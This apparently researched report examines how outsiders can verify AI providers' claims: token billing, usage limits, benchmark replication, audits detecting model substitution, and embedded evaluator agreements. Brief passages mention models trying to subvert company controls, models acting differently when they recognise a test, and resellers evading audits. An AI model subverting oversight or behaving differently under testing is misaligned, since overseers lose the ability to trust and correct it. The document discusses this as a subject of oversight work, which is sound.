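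*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a model to estimate how many reasoning tokens a question and answer should have taken, then compares the estimate with the number billed. This needs no cooperation from the provider, but it is imprecise because honest counts vary a lot. In the drawing comparison, Sol used more output tokens at medium effort (3,511) than at high (3,454), which nobody would have predicted from the settings. The method can expose a bill that is several times too high, but a 10% overcharge would be hard to distinguish from slightly longer reasoning.

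Customers can also watch for changes in token counts. If counts for the same prompts have a standard deviation of 30% of their average, a customer needs about 140 replies in each of two months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise at the usual 95% threshold. The test can show that the bill has grown, but not whether the model is generating more reasoning tokens or the provider is counting tokens differently.

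Response time offers a cruder check on the billed token count. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's output at 45 tokens per second, and at that speed 12,638 tokens take almost five minutes. If the reply arrived after one minute, the customer would have good reason to question the count. But servers can run at different speeds or work on several lines of reasoning at once, so a quick reply doesn't prove the bill is false.

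These studies tested whether their methods work, mostly on simulated inflation, and they are not evidence that any particular company overcharges.

### Subscription limits without numbers

Subscribers usually know even less than API customers, because they pay for an allowance rather than tokens. OpenAI announced that use of Astra was "included within the existing subscription allowances", with credits on sale for anyone who needed more. It did not say how many tokens an allowance contained or how fast Astra would use it up.

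If OpenAI deducts from the allowance in proportion to its API prices, a subscriber can make a rough estimate from the launch-day cost figures. A task on Astra cost 1.75 times as much as one on Sol, so an allowance that covered 100 tasks with Sol would cover about 57 with Astra. OpenAI may use another rule, so the subscriber would have to run the same work on both models to check the estimate.

Anthropic has expressed usage limits as multiples and as hours. It sold its Max plans as five or twenty times the usage of its Pro plan, which doesn't show how much usage either plan allows. In July 2025 it told subscribers that most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4. But a programmer who has an agent read a large project, or runs several agents at once, can use many times as many tokens in an hour as someone who asks short questions.

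A company's stated usage limit can stay the same while the amount of work it covers shrinks. Anthropic thought this had happened by accident in Claude Code in spring 2026, when a bug stopped its servers from reusing stored input and some users reached their limits early. Subscribers noticed the effect but had no published token count to measure it against.

### When the company defines the quantity

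Some published figures describe a company's own operations, and outsiders have no test they could rerun to check them. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The number depends most on what counts as leading. Suppose a researcher chooses the question, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the researcher decides what to do with the result. Either could claim to have led. If Claude clearly led 15 out of 100 pieces of work, people clearly led 60, and the other 25 were mixed like this one, Claude's share could be anything from 15% to 40%, depending on how the rater classified the mixed ones. The share also depends on whether the rater counts tasks, projects or hours, because Claude could lead many small tasks and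 few large projects.

The rise since February is better evidence than the level in August. If the same model rated both months by the same definition, its low figure for February suggests that it rarely credits Claude with work that people clearly led. Mixed cases remain a problem because there are probably more of them now. Anthropic could test the ratings by having people judge a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. An outside evaluator would need access to the same records.

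Google's figure for the energy used by a prompt depends heavily on which equipment is counted. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. This covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, machines kept idle in case demand surges, and overheads such as cooling. When Google counted only the active AI chips, it got 0.10 watt-hours. The wider count is a better measure of the energy needed to run the service, but a rival that published the narrow figure could seem more than twice as efficient with identical machines. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model, send data over the internet or power the user's phone.

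Google's figure is also a median, which can be far below the average. If nine of ten prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and the other uses 5, the median is 0.2 and the average is 0.68. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give less than a third of the electricity used. Google had good reason to choose the median, because a few very long prompts would raise the average well above what a typical prompt uses. But the figure is for a text prompt in a chat app in 2025, and an agent that sends hundreds of requests to finish one task could use far more.

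## What can an outsider verify by testing?

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, but they rarely do. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The researchers made no allowance for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the differences.

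Anyone who tries to rerun an evaluation has to guess at the configuration. In the same collection, 96.5% of results were missing at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, usually the token limit or the temperature. None of the agent benchmark results included the limits on the run. Some of the data comes from copies of leaderboards, so a setting that a company mentioned only in a footnote may count as missing.

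### Do published GPQA Diamond scores hold up?

Epoch AI directly checked developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score with its own. It usually runs this test 16 times per model, at the API's default temperature and with an empty system prompt.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
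|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI counted a gap as significant if it was more than 1.96 times its standard error in either direction. The largest gaps were one standard error, so all eight published scores passed. Epoch AI also considered whether developers might have raised their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one, and found no evidence of it.

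The Mistral score came from an outside evaluator whose results the company had endorsed, which leaves seven self-reported scores. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across the seven is 1.1 points. Chance alone would make six or more of the seven higher about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence of a small upward bias. Epoch AI's test would not have detected a bias of that size, because a gap had to reach 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. The comparison is good evidence that these developers did not greatly exaggerate their scores on this benchmark.

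Some scores fail to replicate even on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because published results often omit the prompt and temperature.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, made a broader comparison and found a larger gap. It matched 194 self-reported scores on 15 benchmarks with independent scores for the same models. The self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the bias did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

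Some large gaps pull the average up. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives an example from GPQA Diamond where the two scores differ by only 0.2 points. It also explains that a language model helped decide which names referred to the same model. Where the records were incomplete, the language model also helped decide whether the two tests had used the same method. Some pairs may therefore compare a developer's best setting with an outsider's standard one. Such a gap would be real and would matter to customers, but it would not make the published score false.

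### Why agent tests are harder to repeat

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that GPQA Diamond has few components. The tester needs the questions, the four possible answers to each, a prompt and a few sampling settings. An agent test also needs a harness, its tools, a container, limits on the run and sometimes a second model that plays a user. Suppose an outsider has an independent 90% chance of matching each unpublished setting. The chance of matching all of them is 81% with two such settings and 35% with ten.

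Even a simple test can go wrong in grading. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer appears in the required format. Under this rule, the older model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Someone repeating the test with a more lenient grader would have published a higher score for the same replies.

An outsider may not be running the same tasks as the developer. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

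GPQA Diamond has also become less useful as a check on current models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. When a model gets nearly everything right, most reasonable configurations will give about the same score, so an outsider who matches the developer's score learns little about how well the developer's figures replicate on harder tests.

Most outsiders can't run a private test or check its grading, because its makers keep the questions secret so that the answers don't end up in training data. Epoch AI publishes full logs of its GPQA Diamond runs, but for FrontierMath it shows the models' work on only ten public questions. A public sample is an imperfect substitute because it may be easier or harder than the private set, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

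Even when the questions are public, an outsider may not be able to run the model as the developer did. Customers can't select a reasoning level that the developer doesn't offer, and Epoch AI has no results for models that companies use only internally. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer reproduce its scores unless the weights are public.

### How many attempts does it take?

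Suppose an outsider wants to know whether two configurations really score 75% and 78%, or whether they are equally good. A common standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and demands an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second figure is the power of the test. For a gap d near a score p, the number of independent attempts on each side is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}270$$

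The number 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Using each score's own variance, instead of the variance at 75% for both, gives about 3,130 attempts. Because the gap is squared, a 10-point difference takes about 290 attempts, while a 1.5-point difference takes about 13,000. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in the Pi harness, so 3,270 attempts would cost about $15,000 for each side.

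Few benchmarks have that many questions. Running the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 17 times would produce enough attempts, but they would not be independent. If the test contains unusually many questions that suit one model, that model has an advantage in every repetition.

Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. The choice of questions then accounts for a third of the variance in a score, and variation in the model's answers for the other two thirds. With K answers to each question, the variance falls to

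$$\frac{1+2/K}{3}$$

of its value for a single run. On 198 questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points for one run, 2.2 points for 16 runs and 2.1 points for an unlimited number. Asking 3,168 different questions once each, the same amount of work as 16 runs, would bring it down to 0.9 points.

How much repetition helps depends on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on MATH500, a mathematics test, the variation due to the questions was much smaller than the total variation, so averaging repeated answers helps a good deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another of Miller's examples, in which extra answers to each question reduced the smallest difference that could be reliably detected from 13.2% to 7.5%.

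Adding questions also improves a test's precision less when the questions come in groups. One reading test that Miller analysed has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

Replicating a score is easier in one respect than comparing two models in general. If the replicator uses the developer's own questions, the choice of questions affects both scores in the same way. Only the variation in the model's answers matters, and repeating the test reduces its effect on the score. Epoch AI's check was therefore more lenient than it needed to be, because its standard errors also covered the choice of questions.

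An outsider can't reduce the error in the developer's score by repeating the test. If random variation in the model's answers accounts for two thirds of the variance, a single run of GPQA Diamond at 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points from that variation. Suppose a company published 78% from one run, and an outsider ran the test a thousand times and averaged 75%. The outsider would know the model's average precisely but still couldn't tell whether the company had exaggerated or had a lucky run.

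Testing agents also takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that nine runs per agent give only an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. A 95% chance requires 15 runs.

### How a black-box audit works

Replication tests how well a model performs, while a black-box audit checks only whether a service is supplying the model it advertises. A reseller could charge for an expensive model, pass some or all of the requests to a cheaper one, and keep the difference. A company that hosts an open-weight model could save money by running a compressed copy.

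The auditor first collects replies from a reference, a trusted source of the model. This can be a copy on the auditor's own machines if the model is open-weight, but for a commercial model it normally has to be the developer's API. The auditor then sends prompts to the suspect service and gives each reply a number for how typical it is of the reference. If the suspect's numbers differ from the reference's by more than chance would explain, the auditor flags the service.

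Because a model's replies vary, the auditor also has to compare the reference with itself to see how large a difference an honest service can produce. The auditor then sets the threshold above nearly all of these differences. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate still flags one honest service in 20. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more substitutions.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether an API is serving the model it claims to serve, using a local copy of that model for comparison. The test used 100 ordinary prompts, with one reply to each from the API and 100 from the local copy. Each reply was scored by where its tokens fell in the local model's list of likely next tokens. If the API's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100 local replies to the same prompt, its rank is 0.37.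 When the same model wrote all the replies, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test flags the API if the ranks are too uneven.

### Random numbers and the cost of an audit

Language models are bad at choosing numbers at random, and their biases differ from model to model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses these differences in an audit called IRIS. The auditor asks for short random strings, such as eight digits, and software measures 179 features of each reply, including how often each digit appears. A program trained on labelled replies then calculates how unusual the reply would be for the reference model. A sufficiently unusual reply counts as evidence that it did not come from that model.

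Suppose a reseller sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute, and a fraction q of the substitute's replies are tells. Each request then exposes the reseller with probability εq, and the chance that m requests all fail to do so is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). To keep the chance of a miss at or below δ, the auditor needs

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

If a reseller sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, and half of the substitute's replies reveal the switch, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of failing to detect the substitution needs ln(20)/(0.1 × 0.5), or about 60 requests. Halving the share of substituted requests doubles the number needed to about 120.

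The formula assumes that honest replies almost never look like tells. A 60-request audit keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% only if fewer than one honest reply in 1,200 looks like a tell. Confirming a rate that low takes about 3,600 replies from the reference, even if none of them looks like a tell. The audit of the suspect needs few requests only because the auditor has already tested the reference. When the two models give similar replies and no clear tells exist, the number of requests grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of substituted requests, so halving ε quadruples the number needed.

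### Obscure facts and surprising words

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts at the edge of their knowledge. Most models give the same answers about well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. On some facts in between, such as the length of a minor river, a model can keep giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often answer differently. The auditor has the reference model propose questions about such facts, keeps those the reference model answers consistently, and counts how often the suspect model answers differently.

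For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the reference contradicted its own earlier answers on three of them (1.3%). Because the true mismatch rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.4%, they use that higher rate to allow for uncertainty. The audit would then flag a service only after about 16 mismatches (7%).

Honest hosts run the same model in different ways, which complicates all such audits. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Hosts choose different temperatures, add system prompts or discourage repeated words, often without documenting it. These choices change all of a service's replies together, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few replies that stand out. The auditor measures how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts one temperature to fit the whole batch, and counts the replies that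 are still far too surprising. The threshold comes from running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Size of an audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test | the model's weights | 100 requests | 39–64% for 4-bit copies, 5–13% for 8-bit copies | 6–9% |
| IRIS | replies from a trusted source of the model | 80 requests | 85% when 30% of requests go to a substitute | 1.7% |
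| KBF | replies from a trusted source of the model | 105–681 questions | 155 of 155 full substitutions | 0 of 16 |
| API-TAIL | the model's weights | 200 requests | at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, at 10% substitution | at most 6.9% |

The detection rates are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. It is much easier to detect that a service has replaced the model on every request than on one request in ten. The rank test's figures are for compressed copies of the same model, which store each number in 4 or 8 bits to save memory. They are averages over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. For 8-bit copies, the test's detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate.

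Some of the rates also leave out hard cases. IRIS's figures exclude 54 of 272 pairs of models because the models were too similar, often from the same family. When API-TAIL tested ordinary replies of up to 400 tokens, it almost never detected one service that supplied the previous release of the same model. When 10% of requests went to that service, doubling the number of requests to 400 made no difference.

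### How far can the false-alarm rates be trusted?

IRIS did worse in independent tests than the table shows. When Fang and colleagues tried it, it flagged 4 of 16 honest services, which would almost never happen if its true false-alarm rate were 1.7%. They then changed the system prompt, the temperature and the background documents supplied with each request, as a business might. With these changes, IRIS raised 6 false alarms in 30 trials and caught 48 of 60 substitutions, while KBF raised no false alarms and caught all 60.

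Mei and colleagues similarly widened the rank test's threshold to cover the legitimate configurations of honest hosts, and the test then detected none of the 10% substitutions in their main comparison. These results come from developers of competing methods, who had to adapt the other audits to their own experiments, so the results may understate what those audits can do. But they show that a false-alarm rate applies only to the kinds of honest variation that the researchers included. In one setup, API-TAIL itself flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time until the researchers added penalties for repeated words to their list of legitimate settings.

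Fang and colleagues repeated the KBF test on 28 newer or freshly enrolled services and again got no false alarms. Zero false alarms out of 44 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

A dishonest reseller could also try to recognise audit requests and send only those to the real model. Requests for random digits are easy to spot, but the rank test and API-TAIL use ordinary prompts, and KBF's questions can take many forms. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the replies that an audit looks for.

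### What a flag means

Fang and colleagues used KBF to test 28 services from six real resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to supply Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and 28 tests at a 5% false-alarm rate could produce one or two flags by chance. But others were far beyond the threshold. One platform's Claude Opus 4.6 service differed from the reference on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% when the reference was tested against itself.

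Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 in both a cheap and an expensive tier. The audit flagged the cheap tier on five of them and the expensive tier on one. One would expect this pattern if some resellers used a cheaper model for the cheap tier, though the researchers say that establishing the cause would take further evidence.

A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, because the same test responds to many kinds of difference. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model, IRIS could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to compression and differences in software. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, another statistical method flagged an honest-looking host every time because its replies lacked a space at the beginning. After they restored the space, the method flagged the host 21% of the time. Accidental faults at hosting companies can also trigger a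 flag.

An auditor has to decide which differences are acceptable before accusing anyone. One customer who paid for a full-precision model may consider an 8-bit copy a substitution, while another may not care as long as the answers are equally good.

### Why audits can't check a launch score

All these methods compare a service with a reference. They can detect when a reseller's service differs from the developer's API, or when a hosting company's service differs from the open weights it claims to run. If the weights are secret, outsiders have nothing independent to compare the developer's own API with.

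A score published at launch is even harder for outsiders to verify. Suppose a company ran a benchmark in September on a checkpoint it never released. An auditor in December can compare the API with another source available then, but has no replies from the September run to examine. If the company published a few, outsiders could see what the model wrote but might not be able to tell which checkpoint wrote it.

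The audits also do not reveal the rest of the configuration. Zhang and colleagues exclude changes in reasoning effort, arguing that a reseller who bills by the token gains nothing from them. The harness is outside the API, so even proof that a service uses the right model does not show what tools, memory or number of attempts produced an old score. In the Claude Code episode, customers had the right model throughout.

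### What customers can record

A customer can audit a service by comparing its current replies with ones saved earlier, which can show that the service has changed since then. Fang and colleagues spent $7.07 preparing 3,696 questions for six leading models. Once the questions are ready, one audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, cheap enough to repeat every month. The method can't detect changes made before the first replies were saved, and a detected change could come from a new checkpoint, new safeguards or a change in how the service handles the questions.

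Epoch AI's public logs are a good example of what to record, since they include every exchange with the model, how the grader scored it and the token counts. A customer should also record the date, the exact model name, the effort level, the version of any product involved, the response time and the reason the reply ended. Without that reason, a reply that the server cut off can look like a mistake by the model.

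Token counts can show whether an effort setting works. If the same prompts use about as many tokens at low effort as at high, the setting may not be reaching the model, as happened at one host that Epoch AI tested. Changes in these counts over time are harder to interpret, and audits of hidden tokens have the same problem. Response times are even more ambiguous, because replies may come faster when the company has bought better machines, fewer people are using the service or the company has switched to a smaller model. Measuring at the same hour each day removes some of the variation.

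The most useful record for most customers is probably a private test drawn from their own work and repeated under fixed settings. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calculates the smallest change that such a test has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations between identical runs. That change is 3.51 standard deviations with three runs on each date, 2.09 with five and 1.32 with ten. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a customer can detect a drop of about 4 points with five runs on each date, or about 2.6 points with ten.

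Smaller changes can appear to go in either direction. With five runs on each date and a true change of half a standard deviation, if the whole comparison is done twice, a third of the time one result will show improvement and the other decline. In one real case, a measured difference of +23.3 points became −9.3 when the researchers repeated the same test.

Some common-sense rules make real changes harder to detect. For example, a customer might trust a change only if it is large compared with the range between the best and worst runs. That range tends to grow as the customer adds runs, so more testing makes the rule less sensitive. With ten runs, the rule requires a change of 7.17 standard deviations, more than five times what the standard statistical test requires.

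Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A customer who tests every week at the 5% threshold should expect two or three a year. Repeating the test after each alarm, and acting only if the second test also raises one, reduces that to about one every eight years. A drop that appears in both tests gives the customer dated examples to send to the provider, which has the server logs and can look for the cause.

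## What do independent evaluators and disclosure rules add?

A provider can look up which checkpoint answered a request or why a reply ended early, but its customers can't. Some outside evaluators get closer access to these records, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few of them work inside the companies.

### Four levels of access

| Evaluator | What it can see | What stays hidden from it |
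|---|---|---|
| Tester using the public API | its own harness, effort level and budget; tokens billed; response times | the model's private reasoning, the server's setup, the developer's own test runs |
| Benchmark owner with private questions | the same, plus questions and answers that the developer has not seen | the same |
| Government institute or laboratory with early checkpoints | how a model behaves before release | later changes to the model, unless it tests again; the configuration behind the developer's own scores |
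| Staff placed inside the company | whatever the agreement covers, which can include source code, raw reasoning and records of past runs | whatever the agreement leaves out |

Artificial Analysis belongs in the first row. It tests many companies' models by the same rules, but if its score differs from a developer's, it has no better way than any other customer to find out why.

ARC Prize controls more of the experiment. It owns the private games, records every move and publishes its testing code, so anyone can see what its harness does. It can also read the notes GPT-6 Astra wrote to itself, which used the model's own shorthand for each game's rules. But in the provider harness, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning the model carries from one request to the next.

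Early checkpoints let an evaluator test a model before customers can use it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and three private laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. An evaluator can run the same test on both to measure how much the model changed, which outsiders could not do when o3's launch scores failed to replicate. But the assessors were looking at risks, not checking the scores on OpenAI's launch slides.

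Some of this outside work does measure capability. OpenAI arranged for external evaluators to test GPT-5 on skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and for METR to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The evaluators made new measurements using their own methods. Their results can show that a developer's general account of a model is plausible, but not how the developer got 80% on some other benchmark.

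Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The argument is about safety, but the point about procedures also applies to scores, since a checkpoint doesn't include the harness and budget the developer used.

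### What the 2026 agreements cover

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it will show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

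OpenAI followed on November 16 with four agreements, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
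| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | six weeks from early December; one public report |

None of these agreements covers the capability scores in launch posts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices.

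Embedded staff could probably check a launch score if a company asked them to. OpenAI says assessors may receive checkpoints, source code and evaluation data where their work requires it, which would let them answer many questions that outsiders can't. Transluce's assignment comes closest to such a check. Its staff will read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, so they may learn how carefully OpenAI runs tests in general.

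The agreements also give less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he too spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), noting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

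Talking to staff could be as useful as reading documents for someone checking a score. OpenAI's launch table for Astra drew on several research teams, and the person who ran a test is the most likely to remember, for example, that half the attempts used a different time limit.

### A published figure checked from inside

METR has used private evidence to check one published figure, although it was not a benchmark score. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor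 of 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the factor had been 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a point nobody could have made without the private report. The wording matters because the estimate informed a judgement about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

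### What evaluators may publish

Readers see this evidence only after the company has had a chance to redact it. Under the METR arrangement, as described in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

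Anthropic had a broader right to redact in the study behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after that announcement. It could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list, in general terms, what it had left out. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence as well as its honesty.

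OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Apollo must redact confidential information when OpenAI asks, including evidence behind its conclusions, but OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

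OpenAI will see Transluce's report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce must leave out all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Leaving out those results would be a serious obstacle if anyone extended the arrangement to launch scores. When a company tests one checkpoint and sells another, as OpenAI did with o3, an evaluator most needs to publish the results for the unreleased model.

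OpenAI can also delay publication. Its protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and treats flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category. A wrong benchmark score gives attackers nothing to exploit, and customers may be using it to choose a model while publication is delayed.

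### The evaluators' own limits

Independent scores also depend on the test configuration. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, the model built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested could not run code. Another evaluator could reasonably have used only PRO-LONG and published a different score for "Astra on ARC-AGI-3".

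Timing also limits what evaluators can say. An evaluator that tests an early checkpoint may have to publish around launch, after the company has changed the model or its safeguards. The result is still accurate for that checkpoint, but it needs a label identifying the version tested, just as a developer's own score does.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are socially close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk.

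Money could also influence the evaluators. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and approves the staff. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down.

These ties are a bigger problem for embedded assessments than for benchmark scores. If METR misjudged private evidence, nobody outside could discover it, whereas a biased score on a public test would eventually conflict with someone else's score. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

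### What good disclosure looks like

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, for example, documents all nine tests in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. For each test, it lists the number of questions and repeats, whether the model may use tools, how answers are scored, and whether the test is private. It also publishes prompt templates, the rules for extracting an answer from a reply, instructions for the models that grade answers, and a version history.

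With these details, a reader can estimate the standard error of a score. HLE-Diamond and the hard part of CritPt, a science test, each count for 10% of the index. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, each asked once, while the hard part of CritPt has 40, each asked five times. If a model scores 50% on both, and its chance of success varies as evenly across questions as in Miller's example, the standard error is about 1.6 points on HLE-Diamond and 5.4 on CritPt. A 4-point lead would be worth some attention on HLE-Diamond but very little on CritPt. Launch tables seldom give enough information for this calculation.

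Artificial Analysis also marks five of the nine tests on the page as private, and these make up 60% of the index. Outsiders can't run those tests to replicate the results, even though they know how Artificial Analysis runs them.

### Proposals for disclosing more

Several researchers want every score to come with a fuller record. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure standard for harnesses and argue that long agent tasks can't support comparisons between models without one. They cite a case in which adding a single search helper to an otherwise identical harness raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points and reversed the order of two models. Disclosing only the harness's name would not have revealed the change.

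Gorinova and colleagues propose that leaderboards require four items with each entry: the model, the harness version, the test version, and a hash of the environment. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from files that changes if the files change, so two testers could confirm that their environments match without comparing every file. Each entry would also include at least one run in which something other than the model changed, such as the harness.

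Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode, and "Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench" describes both results. They work at Tessl, which has built its own harness, so they have some interest in harnesses getting credit, but the scores are public.

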